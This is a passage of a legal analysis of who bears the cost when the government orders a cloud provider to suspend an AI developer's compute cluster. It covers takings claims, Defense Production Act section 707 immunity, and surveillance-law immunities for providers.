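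The Federal Circuit acknowledged that the government can sometimes cause the same loss through regulation without owing compensation. It cited *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), which held that the government had to pay for raisins it required growers to hand over, although it could have limited raisin production without a physical taking. An agency that wants to avoid paying compensation therefore has a reason to leave the cluster idle, even if someone else could use it.

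### Two months out of thirty-six

If the government has not physically taken property, the claimant must show that the regulation went far enough to amount to a taking. Courts use the test from *Penn Central Transportation Co. v. New York City* (1978), in which the Supreme Court let the city block an office tower above Grand Central Terminal without paying the owner. Courts weigh the economic impact on the owner, the owner's reasonable expectations when it invested, and the character of the government's action.

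In the running example, the order removes two months from a 36-month lease, or 5.6% of the term. Claimants who win on economic impact have usually lost most of their property's value. The developer would prefer to measure the loss against a shorter period, such as the current year, which would raise the share to 17%. It could also argue that two months matter more when its rivals are about to release a better model.

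*Tahoe-Sierra Preservation Council v. Tahoe Regional Planning Agency* (2002) makes such a claim hard to win. A planning agency had banned building around Lake Tahoe for 32 months while it drew up rules to protect the water. Landowners argued that losing all use of their land during that period was automatically a taking. The Supreme Court held that a court must consider the property as a whole, including its value after the ban ends. A judge following that approach would compare the two months with the full lease. The provider's position is worse because its machines will probably outlast the lease.

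The government may owe compensation even for a temporary loss. In *Arkansas Game and Fish Commission v. United States* (2012), federal engineers changed how they released water from a dam and repeatedly flooded a state forest over several years. The floods receded each time, but they killed or damaged more than 18 million board feet of timber. The Supreme Court held that temporary flooding could be a taking and told courts to consider its duration and severity, whether the damage was intended or foreseeable, and what the owner could reasonably expect.

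The developer can cite this case to seek compensation for the $30 million of lost computation. The order lasted only two months, but it permanently destroyed the unsaved work, as the floods destroyed the trees. An agency that demands an immediate stop can foresee that loss. If the provider cut the power sooner than the order required, the government would argue that the provider caused the damage. A court might also refuse to extend the case to data in a computer's memory, because the floods physically entered land.

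The parties' expectations also favour the government. A developer whose lease permits suspension on a regulator's demand has accepted in writing that this might happen, so the clause that excuses the provider also weakens the developer's claim against the government. A developer that signed after the Commerce Department's order of June 2026 had further warning.

### How much the government would owe

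A successful claimant receives the market value of the property taken, but the government does not pay for every loss that follows. In *Mitchell v. United States* (1925), the government paid for land it acquired for a military proving ground, but the Supreme Court awarded the owners nothing for the destruction of their business there. A developer should therefore not expect compensation for any of the $400 million in lost revenue.

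The contract determines how the developer and provider would divide compensation for the machines' use. Suppose that the market rent has risen to $60 million a month, while the developer's lease still costs $50 million. Two months' use of the cluster is then worth $120 million. If the contract cancels the developer's fees for those months, the developer loses only its favourable price, worth $20 million, and the provider loses $100 million in rent. If the developer must keep paying, the provider loses nothing and the developer could claim the whole $120 million. The government would owe $120 million in either case. These figures assume that a court has found a taking, which *Omnia* and *Central Eureka* make unlikely.

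### Orders outside the agency's power

A developer's argument that the order was illegal can conflict with its takings claim for compensation, which requires the government to have authorised the act. If an official had no power to bind the United States, the act may not count as the government's.

In 2021 the Supreme Court allowed a ruling against the CDC's eviction ban to take effect and said that the challengers were virtually certain to succeed in showing that the CDC had exceeded its power. When landlords sought compensation, the government argued that it did not have to pay because the ban had been unauthorised. The Court of Federal Claims agreed and dismissed the case in 2022.

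The Federal Circuit reversed 2–1. Judge Prost assumed that the ban exceeded the CDC's statutory power but held that an unlawful act can still be "authorized" under takings law. The court will usually treat an act as authorized if officials acted within the normal scope of their duties, for example by carrying out a statute in good faith, but not if they went beyond those duties or broke an explicit prohibition from Congress. Here, the CDC's job was to stop disease from spreading between states, the President had asked it to consider a ban, and Congress had extended the ban by a month.

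Two older cases limit when the government owes compensation. In *Hooe v. United States* (1910), a federal agency occupied the basement of a building after Congress had set a fixed sum as full payment for the rent. The owners could not recover more. In *United States v. North American Transportation & Trading Co.* (1920), an army general took a company's property, but Congress had given that power only to the Secretary of War. The government owed nothing for the general's action until the Secretary approved it.

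Under *Darby*, a developer would probably overcome this obstacle if the Commerce Department had read an export-control statute too broadly in good faith. Its claim would probably fail if the order came from an official without delegated authority. A halt statute could accidentally create the same problem. Suppose the statute forbids any suspension beyond thirty days without a judge's approval, and the agency keeps the cluster off for two months without seeking it. The second month violates an explicit prohibition, so the government could argue that it owes nothing for that month. The developer would then lose its claim because of a limit meant to protect it, unless the statute also required the government to pay for orders that exceed the limit.

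Judge Dyk dissented, arguing that more than a century of Supreme Court decisions required treating an act as unauthorised whenever the official exceeds the statute under which he acts. In his view, people harmed by such an order should ask a court to stop it. The majority objected that the government could then resist for months in court, lose, and avoid paying because its order had been unauthorised.

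A developer would have few alternatives if Judge Dyk's view prevailed. As he pointed out when the court refused to rehear the case, federal law shields officials from personal liability for torts they commit in the course of their work. It also bars tort claims against the government over policy judgments. The provider may have a good-faith excuse for breaching the contract even if the order was invalid. The developer could therefore bear the entire loss even if it won its challenge to the order.

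### What has happened since Darby

In *Darby Development Company, Inc. v. United States* (2025), the Federal Circuit refused the government's request that all its active judges rehear the case, with three of the ten participating judges dissenting. Judge Chen supported the refusal but called both readings of "authorized" reasonable and urged the Supreme Court to settle the question. The Justice Department (2025) obtained an extension until 3 November 2025 to seek Supreme Court review. It did not file by then, according to Poist (2025) in *DOJ Abandons Effort to Reverse Industry’s Moratorium Lawsuit Win*, published by a landlords' association that had backed the suit. *Darby* therefore remains binding on the Court of Federal Claims, but the Supreme Court could overturn it in another case.

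The landlords have won only the right to pursue their claim, since the Federal Circuit was deciding whether to dismiss the complaint. *Landlords want $1.5 billion bailout from federal government over lost pandemic payments* (Casey, 2026) reports that settlement talks were under way by May 2026, when more than 1,500 owners hoped to recover up to $1.5 billion. Multifamily Dive counted 2,633 claims after a new complaint at the end of August. Earlier complaints had sought $26 billion, but one of the landlords' lawyers expected the government to pay about $1 billion. A developer that sued the same way could wait six years or more to recover a fraction of its loss, which is little use to a company that must pay for computing every month.

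### Whether Congress can abolish the claim against the provider

Congress might prefer to give providers complete immunity from developers' claims. The Constitution's Contracts Clause bars states, but not Congress, from impairing contracts, so developers would have to rely on the Fifth Amendment's Due Process and Takings Clauses.

*Duke Power Co. v. Carolina Environmental Study Group* (1978) concerned a federal law that capped total liability for a nuclear accident at $560 million. People living near two planned power plants argued that the cap deprived them of their right to sue for full damages. The Supreme Court upheld the cap. It doubted that due process requires Congress to offer a substitute when it abolishes a common-law claim, but it did not decide that question because it thought the law provided a reasonable replacement for suing a company that might go bankrupt. Victims would have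 a guaranteed fund and would not have to prove negligence, and Congress had promised to consider further help if the fund ran out.

*Dames & Moore v. Regan* (1981) is closer to a suspended lease because the claimant already had a contract. An American engineering firm was suing Iran's atomic energy agency for about $3.4 million in unpaid bills. To end the hostage crisis, President Carter agreed to move such claims from American courts to an international tribunal, and President Reagan carried out the agreement. The Supreme Court upheld the suspension of the lawsuits, partly because the tribunal could award payment. The Court did not decide whether the suspension took the firm's property, but left the firm free to seek compensation in the Court of Claims if the tribunal paid too little.

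Neither decision directly approves a statute that extinguishes a developer's claim and offers nothing in return. Such a statute would be legally safest for leases signed after it takes effect, because the developer would know the rule and could negotiate the price accordingly. It would be harder to defend for leases already in force because, under *Omnia*, a contract is property, although Congress may often change economic rules in ways that defeat existing contracts. Cancelling a claim after the shut-off would be riskiest, because courts treat a legal claim that has already arisen as a form of property for due process purposes.

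Congress could remove much of this risk by letting the developer claim against the government or a compensation fund instead of the provider. If the statute abolished the claim without mentioning compensation, the developer could still bring a takings claim under the Tucker Act, because courts assume that this remedy is available unless Congress clearly withdraws it. That takings claim might fail under *Omnia*, however.

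### How the provider could recover from the government

Before cutting off the developer, a provider without immunity will want the government to promise repayment. The agency usually cannot promise to cover whatever a court awards the developer, because that promise has no upper limit and could exceed any appropriation. The Anti-Deficiency Act forbids federal officials to commit money that Congress has not appropriated, unless another law allows it, and knowing violations can lead to prosecution. The Supreme Court cited this restriction as one reason for refusing to read an unwritten indemnity into a government contract in *Hercules v. United States* (1996). An official's assurance that the government will "take care of" any lawsuits is therefore unreliable.

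Public Law 85-804, passed in 1958, is the main exception. It lets the President authorise certain agencies to make or change contracts to help national defence. Under an executive order, those agencies can indemnify contractors for risks that the contract defines as unusually hazardous or nuclear, even if the payments would exceed the funds available.

A cloud provider would have trouble using this law. The provider needs a contract with the agency, and a suspension order is not a contract. The agency would also have to agree that cutting off an AI customer creates an unusually hazardous risk, a description that suits a dangerous model better than a lawsuit about fees. The standard indemnity clause covers third-party claims for death, injury, and damage to property or loss of its use, along with reasonable legal costs. It might cover a claim for the $30 million of destroyed computation, but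 probably not one for unearned fees or lost profits. It would not cover the provider's own lost rent.

Section 606 of the Communications Act (47 U.S.C. 606) offers a model for paying the owner directly. When the President has proclaimed a state or threat of war, he may close facilities for wire communication or let a government department use or control them. Under subsection (e), the President determines just compensation for that use or control and certifies the amount to Congress, which must appropriate it. An owner who thinks the amount is too low receives 75% of it and can sue for the rest.

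If the President certified $80 million for the two months and the provider believed it was owed $100 million, the provider would receive $60 million and sue for the other $40 million. It would have most of the money during the lawsuit, which matters to a company with loans to repay on the machines.

The section provides compensation for "use or control" by the government but does not clearly extend it to a facility that the President merely closes. This preserves the distinction between the seized coal mine and the closed gold mines. Lawyers would also dispute whether an AI data centre is a facility for wire communication. The section directs payment to owners, so a developer that had to keep paying rent on a closed cluster could not count on receiving any compensation.

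## Section 707 of the Defense Production Act

Section 707 of the Defense Production Act shields companies that comply with orders under the Act from liability, and its wording is broad enough to defeat most of a suspended developer's claims against its cloud provider. Congress passed the Act in 1950, at the start of the Korean War, so that the President could direct private industry for national defence. However, Congress wrote the Act mainly for orders that make a supplier serve the government first, rather than orders to stop serving a customer.

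Title I of the Act authorizes these orders. An agency usually marks a contract as a "rated order", which the supplier must accept, with some exceptions, and perform before its ordinary commercial work. Federal agencies issued more than 2.5 million rated contracts and orders between the 2018 and 2024 financial years, according to government auditors' figures in *Defense Production Act Lapse*, by the law firm Haynes Boone. The firm explains that section 707 lets a contractor put those orders first without facing breach-of-contract claims from the commercial customers who have to wait.

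### What the words cover

Under section 707, codified at 50 U.S.C. 4557, no one is liable for damages or penalties for an act or failure to act that results "directly or indirectly" from complying with an order, rule or regulation issued under the Act. The protection remains even if a court later declares the order invalid.

"Damages or penalties" clearly includes the $30 million of repeated computation and the $400 million of lost revenue in the running example. The phrase fits the $100 million in fees less well. A developer that paid in advance can argue that it wants a refund for a service it never received rather than damages. If the developer has withheld the fees, the provider would be suing, and section 707 gives it no right to payment. The contract would therefore still determine who pays for the idle cluster. The developer could also ask for an injunction, for example to make the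 provider release checkpoints that the order does not cover.

The provider needs protection both for cutting off access, which is an "act", and for not supplying the cluster for the next two months, which is a "failure to act".

The phrase "directly or indirectly" could also protect the provider against claims by other customers. Suppose the provider cannot disconnect the developer without switching off network equipment that two other customers share. Their losses result indirectly from compliance, even though the order does not name them. If the provider instead drops those two customers as a precaution because they also train AI models, their losses result from its own choice rather than from compliance.

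In 1952 Congress deleted the word "his" before "compliance", so the section now seems to protect a company whose failure results from someone else's compliance. That company could be the developer. If its customers sue because its service went down, the developer can argue that it failed them only because the provider obeyed the order.

Section 707 does not mention good faith, unlike the Uniform Commercial Code's excuse for sellers, so a provider that privately doubts an order can apparently obey it and keep its protection. A court might be less willing to protect a provider that had lobbied for the order to get out of an unprofitable lease, because it could find that the lobbying caused the loss.

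The implementing rules add little to the statute. The Commerce Department's rules on priorities and allocations, in 15 CFR part 700, repeat the protection and apply it to the department's "official actions", which include a written directive to a single company. An Energy Department rule, 10 CFR 221.34, does the same for orders to supply the military with petroleum. These rules help a provider by tying the protection to specific documents, but an agency cannot extend the protection by regulation beyond what Congress enacted.

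### Which government demands count as orders

The leading case on section 707 is *Eastern Air Lines v. McDonnell Douglas* (1976). Eastern had ordered about a hundred jets in the 1960s. Ninety arrived late, by an average of roughly 80 days, while the Vietnam War was taking up engines, parts and skilled labour. A jury awarded the airline about $24.5 million.

Some of the military work that delayed Eastern's jets had formal priority ratings, but officials had also informally pressed manufacturers to put military orders first. The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, overturned the award and ordered a new trial. It accepted that informal priorities could excuse a delay, partly because the government could have imposed the same priorities formally, but the manufacturer still had to show that those priorities had caused the delay.

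Courts took a stricter view of government direction during the COVID-19 pandemic, though under a different law. On 28 April 2020 President Trump signed an executive order under the Defense Production Act about keeping meat and poultry plants open. Workers and their families sued Tyson Foods over infections at its plants. Tyson tried to move the cases from state to federal court, arguing that it had acted under federal officers. The Eighth Circuit rejected this argument in *Buljic v. Tyson Foods* (2021), as did the Fifth Circuit in *Glenn v. Tyson Foods* (2022).

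The executive order gave the Secretary of Agriculture the power to issue orders but did not itself require Tyson to do anything. Other officials had encouraged, but had not required, the company to stay open. In *Buljic*, the workers had also caught the virus before the President signed the order.

Neither decision overrules *Eastern*, because the law on moving cases to federal court requires a closer relationship with the government than section 707 does. But they suggest that if a president announced that dangerous AI systems must be switched off, a court might find that a provider acting on the announcement alone had not complied with any order. The provider should ask for a written instruction that names the customer, cites Title I and comes from an official with delegated authority.

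### A defence without reimbursement

In *Hercules v. United States* (1996), two makers of the herbicide Agent Orange, Hercules and Thompson, tried to recover from the government what they had paid to settle claims by Vietnam veterans. Hercules had paid about $18.8 million of the manufacturers' joint $180 million settlement, and Thompson, a much smaller company, about $3.1 million. The government had ordered the herbicide under the Defense Production Act, and the companies argued that section 707 showed an intention to protect them from the cost.

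The Supreme Court disagreed, holding that the section provides "immunity, not indemnity". If a court holds a company liable despite section 707, the government has not promised to reimburse it. A provider that settles with the developer to avoid a long case therefore cannot use the section to recover the settlement, and it must also pay its own legal fees.

The Court also described section 707 as a "defense to liability", but did not have to decide whether it protects a company from standing trial. After *GEO Group v. Menocal*, it looks more like a defense than an immunity from trial, because the section prevents a court from holding a company liable but does not forbid the lawsuit. A provider might still win early if the parties agree on what the order required and what the provider did.

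### The dispute over tort claims

*Hercules* did not settle whether section 707 blocks tort claims such as the veterans'. The wording suggests that it does, because "any act or failure to act" is not limited to breaches of contract. Section 708 of the Act supports the same reading. It denies companies any immunity or defence under antitrust law, except for certain agreements the government has approved. If section 707 covered only contract claims, Congress would have had less reason to make clear that antitrust claims remain available.

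On a narrower reading, Congress meant to protect suppliers only from claims by customers whose orders had to wait. The other sentence of section 707 forbids suppliers to charge more for rated orders or otherwise discriminate against them, so the whole section appears to deal with competing orders. Barring injured bystanders from suing would be a much larger step than barring claims by delayed customers. Contractors would also have had less need for indemnities under Public Law 85-804 if section 707 already blocked claims for death and injury.

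A court that adopted the narrower reading could still apply section 707 to the developer's negligence claim, because the developer is a customer with a purely financial loss. The provider would then need to show that compliance caused the loss. If the order demanded an immediate stop, obeying it caused the $30 million loss of computation. If the provider cut the power sooner than the order required, that was its own decision, and section 707 should not protect it on either reading.

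The antitrust exception could matter to a provider that sells its own AI models. The developer might accuse the provider of agreeing with another company to use the order to remove a competitor. Section 707 would give the provider no defence to that claim, though the developer would still have to prove the agreement.

### Whether Title I allows an order to stop serving a customer

On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met the head of Anthropic and threatened to use the Act to force the company to supply its technology unless it accepted the Pentagon's terms by that Friday. Anthropic objected to the use of its models for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. The Pentagon later designated the company a supply-chain risk.

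In *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*, the law professor Rozenshtein (2026) distinguished two kinds of power in Title I. Agencies routinely use the priority power, which moves the government to the front of the queue for an existing product. A much less familiar part of Title I lets the President make companies accept contracts and lets him "allocate materials, services, and facilities". He may do so "in such manner, upon such conditions, and to such extent" as he considers necessary or appropriate for national defence.

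A suspension order would have to rely mainly on the power to allocate. The government could argue that deciding who gets a cluster includes denying it to one customer. The Act defines facilities to include buildings and services relating to their use, which could cover a data centre. The Commerce Department's rules also allow allocation directives that require a company to stop producing something or that prohibit the use of selected services or facilities.

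The government has closed businesses under similar wording before. The 1942 order at issue in *Central Eureka*, which shut gold mines, relied on a wartime law that let the President allocate materials in almost the same terms as the Act. The Act's definition of national defence also includes homeland security and protecting critical infrastructure, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). An agency could therefore argue that suspending a developer whose model was attacking the power grid served national defence.

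The developer's best reply is that allocation means sharing out something scarce. The gold-mine order was meant to free workers and equipment for copper mining, but a suspension order that leaves the cluster idle gives nobody else any computing power. The Commerce Department's rules generally reserve allocation for shortages that the priority power cannot adequately address, or for cases where using priorities would severely disrupt normal supply. If the agency issues the order because it thinks the model is dangerous, it is using a supply law to regulate safety.

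The government has also rarely used the allocation power since the Korean War, according to work by the former military appeals judge James Baker that Rozenshtein cites. It used the power to redirect medical supplies during the pandemic, but that differs from ordering a company to stop serving a customer. A court would therefore have few precedents for such an order.

The major questions doctrine adds to the difficulty, because courts applying it expect Congress to speak clearly before they accept that an agency has a power of great economic or political importance. Rozenshtein notes that the Supreme Court recently used it against the core of the Trump administration's emergency tariffs. The government can reasonably answer that Title I openly authorises some direction of the economy, but he argues that this answer weakens as a demand moves away from priority access to existing products.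 A general power to shut down AI developers would be very far from such access.

According to Taxpayers for Common Sense, an advocacy group, Congress let several of the Act's original powers expire in 1953, including the power to requisition property. The developer could make the lesser argument that the surviving powers should not become a substitute for the expired ones. The government would respond that stopping a service is not requisitioning it, and that the allocation power survived the 1953 changes.

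On balance, Title I would support a suspension order if the government needed the chips for defence work and could not get enough of them by other means. It offers much weaker support to an agency that wants to stop a training run because it thinks the model is unsafe. The agency would be relying on one broad verb, and it might lose in court well before the two months were over.

### Taking over the cluster with a rated order

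The government could achieve much the same result by renting the cluster itself. It would place a rated order for all the capacity, and the provider would have to remove the developer to fill it. Section 707 would apply in its most familiar form, because a government order would have displaced a commercial customer.

Rozenshtein explains that, by default, a company may reject a rated order for a service it does not provide or from a buyer that won't meet its regular terms. A provider that rents out clusters could not easily use either ground against an agency paying the normal price. It also could not charge the government more than it charges a comparable customer. If the comparable price were the developer's $50 million a month, the agency would pay $100 million for the two months.

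| | Order to leave the cluster idle | Rated order for the whole cluster |
|---|---|---|
| Authority under Title I | Doubtful | Strong, if the agency needs the computing |
| Who pays for the machines | Developer or provider, depending on their contract | Government |
| Provider's protection against the developer's damages claims | Uncertain, because the order may fall outside the Act | Strong |

The developer should not have to pay for machines the government is renting, but it would still lose the $30 million and the $400 million. Section 707 would probably stop it from recovering either sum from the provider, and *Omnia* would make a takings claim over the lost lease difficult.

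An agency that rented the cluster and left it switched off would have trouble defending this approach. The developer would argue that the government did not need the computing and was using the rated order as a pretext to make the developer stop. The agency might respond by running other work on the machines, but it would need a real defence use for a very large cluster at short notice.

### When the order is outside the Act

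Section 707 protects those who comply with an order that later proves invalid, but only if the order was "issued pursuant to" the Act. The two parts of this rule can conflict, because one of the most common reasons courts strike down an order is that the statute did not authorise it.

A provider would argue that officials with delegated authority issue an order under the Act if they cite Title I and address the order to the provider, even if they misunderstand their powers. Otherwise, the provider would say, section 707 would not protect companies when they most needed it, and every recipient would have to predict a court's decision before obeying. A developer would answer that an agency cannot bring an order under the Act merely by citing it. On that reading, section 707 would cover an order with a missing finding or a procedural defect, but not a kind of order that Title I never allowed.

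The broader reading seems better for an order with a plausible basis in Title I, because the provider cannot easily investigate the agency's powers and the developer can challenge the order itself. Protecting a provider would be harder to justify if it obeyed an official who had no authority under the Act, or who cited the Act for something unrelated to national defence.

A provider has little incentive to challenge a doubtful order. Wilful disobedience is a crime, though the maximum fine of $10,000 is tiny compared with a $530 million lawsuit. Rozenshtein, drawing on the AI law researcher Charlie Bullock, expected that Anthropic would comply under protest and immediately ask a court to block an order. A provider with section 707 protection could simply comply. The developer would then have to go to court quickly, and would need a copy of the order to do so.

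Section 707 does not protect compliance with orders issued under other statutes. It therefore does not cover an order that relies only on export-control law, such as the Commerce Department's order of June 2026. It also would not cover a shutdown order under the Homeland Security bill, so Congress would need to add a shield to that bill to protect providers. An agency might also cite the Defense Production Act to help the provider, but a court could reject that if Title I plainly did not apply.

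If section 707 does not apply, the provider can still rely on any suspension clause in its contract and on the common-law excuse for obeying government orders. These may protect it against a contract claim just as well as section 707 would. The lack of section 707 protection hurts the provider most if it signed a New York lease after June 2026 without a suspension clause, because the developer can then argue that the order was foreseeable. Section 707 would have made that argument irrelevant.

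### A permanent shield for a temporary power

Most of the Act expires unless Congress renews it, but section 707 is one of four provisions exempt from the expiry clause, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025). Title I lapsed on 30 September 2025, and Congress has since revived or extended it for only a few months at a time.

| Renewal | New expiry date |
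|---|---|
| November 2025 | 30 January 2026 |
| December 2025 | 30 September 2026 |
| September 2026 | 11 December 2026 |

The latest date comes from the Senate text of a temporary funding law, published in the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Authorizing Extensions* (2026). The President signed that law in early September, according to GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*. Title I was therefore still in force in early December 2026, but had only days left. Congress had passed the December 2025 renewal in the annual defence bill, and Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) described this year's bill as facing an uncertain future after the midterm elections.

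Agencies continued to issue rules under the Act despite the deadline. In early December the Interior Department issued rules on rated orders and allocations for energy (Headwaters Wire, *Interior issues interim rule setting Defense Production Act energy priority procedures*, 2026). Such rules could affect a data centre's power supply, but they do not give the department control over the centre's computing services.

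A provider that obeyed a valid order before the expiry date would keep its protection afterwards, because section 707 remains in force. Obeying an order issued during a lapse would be much riskier. The provider could argue that it complied with an order that later proved invalid, but the developer would reply that officials cannot issue an order under a power that has expired.

An order issued before the Act expires and still in force afterward is more complicated. The Act lets the government and companies continue to carry out any "contract, guarantee, commitment or other obligation" entered into before the lapse. Haynes Boone explains that this covers existing rated contracts, and that agencies can arguably issue new rated orders under some of them. A suspension order is not a contract. A court might call it an "other obligation", but "entered into" does not naturally describe an order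 that an agency imposed without the provider's agreement.

Suppose in the running example the agency issues the order on 1 December 2026 and withdraws it at the end of January, and Congress does not renew Title I. About $18 million of the $100 million in fees is for the days up to 11 December, and about $82 million is for the days after. If Title I authorised the order, the provider would have good protection against damages for the first period. Its protection for the second would depend on whether a court treated the suspension as an existing obligation. Before 11 December, the provider should ask the agency to confirm in writing what happens next and, if the suspension is to continue, to give another legal basis for it.

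### What the reform bill would change

A House bill, H.R. 7688, would extend the Act to 30 September 2031. The House Committee on Financial Services approved it by 41 votes to none in April 2026, but by mid-August nobody had introduced a matching bill in the Senate, according to the Congressional Research Service. If the bill does not become law before the current Congress ends in January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

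As introduced, the U.S. House of Representatives' *DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) would renumber section 707 as section 307, leave its wording unchanged and keep it permanent. It would therefore leave the section's uncertainties unresolved, including the dispute over torts and the meaning of "pursuant to". The bill would also raise the maximum fine for wilfully disobeying a Title I order from $10,000 to $100,000.

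The changes to Title I are larger. The bill deletes the words "or appropriate", so the President could use Title I only when "necessary" for national defence. The bill would also require a declared national emergency, a declared natural disaster or a public health emergency. The Congressional Research Service describes this as a condition on any use of Title I, but in the introduced text it appears in the subsection that limits control over the "general distribution" of a material in the civilian market. The government could therefore argue that the condition does not apply to an order cutting off one customer. Even if it did apply, the President could meet it by declaring a national emergency.

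The bill would also limit control over the general distribution of a material to one year, with a possible extension of 180 days. That limit would not help a developer facing a two-month suspension. The bill does not expressly authorize the suspension of an AI service, so the argument over the meaning of "allocate" would continue.

The bill would change where the developer could bring that argument. Only the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, could hear a civil action challenging government action under the Act. The developer's contract suit against the provider would not obviously count as such a challenge, so it could probably still go ahead in New York. But if the provider relied on section 707 and the developer answered that the order was outside the Act, the New York court would have to decide whether it could rule on that question or should wait for the D.C. Circuit.

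## Immunities in surveillance and communications law

Surveillance law gives cloud providers stronger shields than section 707 of the Defense Production Act, but it protects different conduct. A provider that gives the government a customer's messages or files risks a privacy suit from that customer, so Congress has barred such suits when the provider has the required legal document. Three statutes contain most of these shields. The Wiretap Act covers communications the government intercepts in transit, the Stored Communications Act covers files and records a provider already holds, and the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) covers surveillance for foreign intelligence.

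### The documents that protect a provider

| Provision | What the provider relies on | Protected conduct | Good faith |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wiretap Act, 18 U.S.C. 2511(2)(a)(ii) | Court order, statutory authorisation, or written certification from the Attorney General or another authorised official | Providing information, facilities or assistance | Not a condition |
| Wiretap Act, 18 U.S.C. 2520(d) | Court order, subpoena, statutory authorisation or an officer's emergency request | Acts done in reliance on it | Required |
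| Stored Communications Act, 18 U.S.C. 2703(e) | Court order, warrant, subpoena, statutory authorisation or certification | Providing information, facilities or assistance | Not a condition |
| Stored Communications Act, 18 U.S.C. 2707(e) | The same documents as section 2520(d), or a request to preserve records | Acts done in reliance on it | Required |
| FISA section 702, 50 U.S.C. 1881a(i) | Written directive from the Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence | Providing information, facilities or assistance | Not a condition |

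A certification can take the place of a court order. Under the U.S. Code's *Wire and Electronic Communications Interception and Interception of Oral Communications* (2024), the chapter that contains the Wiretap Act, an official must certify that the law requires no warrant or court order, that the request meets all statutory requirements, and that the government needs the specified help. The certification must also describe the help and set a time limit. The provider can rely on it without investigating whether the surveillance is lawful, but must stay within its terms. If the certification covers thirty days and the provider keeps intercepting for forty, the certification doesn't protect it for the last ten.

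When immunity does not depend on good faith, a judge can compare the government's order with what the provider did and dismiss the suit if they match. Good faith matters more when the order turns out to be defective. In *Jacobson v. Rose* (1978), the Ninth Circuit required defendants relying on a wiretap order to show that they honestly and reasonably believed they were acting legally. Proving this can require evidence about what a company's staff knew.

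A provider can still get a lawsuit dismissed early. In *Matthew Edward Alexander v. Verizon Wireless Services, L.L.C.*, a man sued Verizon in Louisiana for giving his information to an officer who had claimed there was an emergency. The Fifth Circuit, in an opinion by Judge Elrod, agreed that Verizon had relied on the officer in good faith and upheld the dismissal of the complaint.

The Stored Communications Act also lets an agency ask a provider to preserve records while the agency seeks a court order. The provider must keep them for 90 days, and the agency can extend this once. Section 2707(e) lists these requests among the documents that support its good-faith defence. In the running example, an agency could use one to make the provider keep a copy of the developer's checkpoints, but the request would not justify the provider's refusal to give the developer its own copy.

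### Section 702 directives

Section 702 of FISA lets US agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad without individual warrants. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court approves the general rules each year, and the Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence then send directives to companies. A company that complies is immune from suits over the help it gives, and the government must pay it at the prevailing rate.

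The company can also ask the surveillance court to change or cancel a directive. A judge must decide within five days whether the challenge is frivolous and, if it is not, must normally rule on it within another 30 days. Yahoo used a similar right in 2007 to challenge directives under a predecessor law, and lost. The government had threatened to fine it $250,000 a day if it kept refusing to comply.

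Section 702 is no longer in force, although collection continues. Congress had set it to expire in April 2026 but then granted a ten-day extension (Guariglia 2026, *Keep Pushing*). It finally lapsed on 12 June, a day after the House rejected another short extension by 218 votes to 198 (IBTimes UK, *Trump Administration Accused of Concealing Secret Court Ruling on Warrantless Surveillance*). The surveillance court had already approved collection until March 2027. *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?* (Banner and Backbone) reports that Congress had still not renewed the law in late November, and that Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, argued it needed to act soon so that companies would not refuse to comply.

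Companies that received directives before the lapse have little reason to worry about lawsuits. The transition rules in the *FISA Amendments Act of 2008*, as amended in 2024, keep those directives in effect until they expire and preserve their liability protection. A company that receives a new directive after the lapse has a harder decision. The government can argue that the rules also preserve the yearly authorisation and therefore the power to issue directives under it, but the company might reasonably ask the surveillance court to confirm this before complying.

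The 2024 amendments also widened the class of companies that must comply. FISA already covered telephone companies, email services and providers of "remote computing", meaning computer storage or processing offered to the public. Congress added any other service provider with access to equipment that is or may be used to carry or store communications. It exempted entities that serve mainly as hotels or other public accommodation, homes, community facilities or restaurants.

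The old definition probably covered most cloud companies. A company that leases whole clusters to a few AI developers could have argued that it was excluded because it did not serve the public, but the new category has no such requirement. The new category would probably include such a company because the company's servers can store communications, even if the developers use them only for training.

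### Hepting v. AT&T and immunity after the fact

In December 2005, the *New York Times* revealed that the National Security Agency (NSA) had been monitoring some Americans' international communications without court orders since 2001. The next month, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, sued AT&T on behalf of its customers in *Hepting v. AT&T*. The customers relied partly on documents from Mark Klein, a retired AT&T technician. He described a room in the company's San Francisco building that received copies of internet traffic and that he believed the NSA controlled.

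AT&T argued that the Wiretap Act protected it, but the government said the existence of any certification was a state secret. In July 2006, Judge Vaughn Walker refused to dismiss the case. He also rejected AT&T's claim to qualified immunity, because no reasonable company could have thought the alleged mass surveillance was legal. AT&T and the government appealed, while dozens of similar suits against telephone companies moved to the same judge.

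In July 2008, before the appeals court had ruled, Congress added a new immunity to FISA. Under 50 U.S.C. 1885a, reproduced in the U.S. Code's *Protection of Persons Assisting the Government*, a court must promptly dismiss a suit over assistance to an intelligence agency if the Attorney General certifies any of five things:

- the company acted under an order of the surveillance court
- it had a written certification under the Wiretap Act or a similar one for national security requests
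- it had a directive under section 702 or certain other FISA powers
- it helped with a counterterrorism programme that the President authorised between 11 September 2001 and 17 January 2007, after a written request stating that the programme was lawful
- it did not provide the alleged help

The court must accept the certificate if substantial evidence supports it, which is a low standard. The judge does not decide whether the surveillance was legal. If the Attorney General declares that disclosure would harm national security, the judge reviews the evidence in private and may not reveal which of the five grounds applied. The public therefore cannot tell from a dismissal whether the company helped the government. Either side can appeal immediately.

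Attorney General Michael Mukasey filed his certification in September 2008, and Judge Walker dismissed the suits against the companies in June 2009. The Ninth Circuit upheld the immunity in December 2011. The customers argued that Congress had given its lawmaking power to the Attorney General by letting him decide whether to file a certification. The court found that Congress had guided him adequately by specifying what he had to certify. It also rejected the argument that the secret procedure denied the customers due process, noting that they could still sue the government. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2012.

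In a related case, Verizon customers argued that the new law had taken their property by cancelling their claims. The Ninth Circuit told them to seek compensation in the Court of Federal Claims. If Congress passed a similar law while a developer's suit against the provider was pending, the developer would be told the same. The provider would leave the case, and the developer would have to prove that losing its $530 million claim was a taking.

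### The dispute over retroactive immunity

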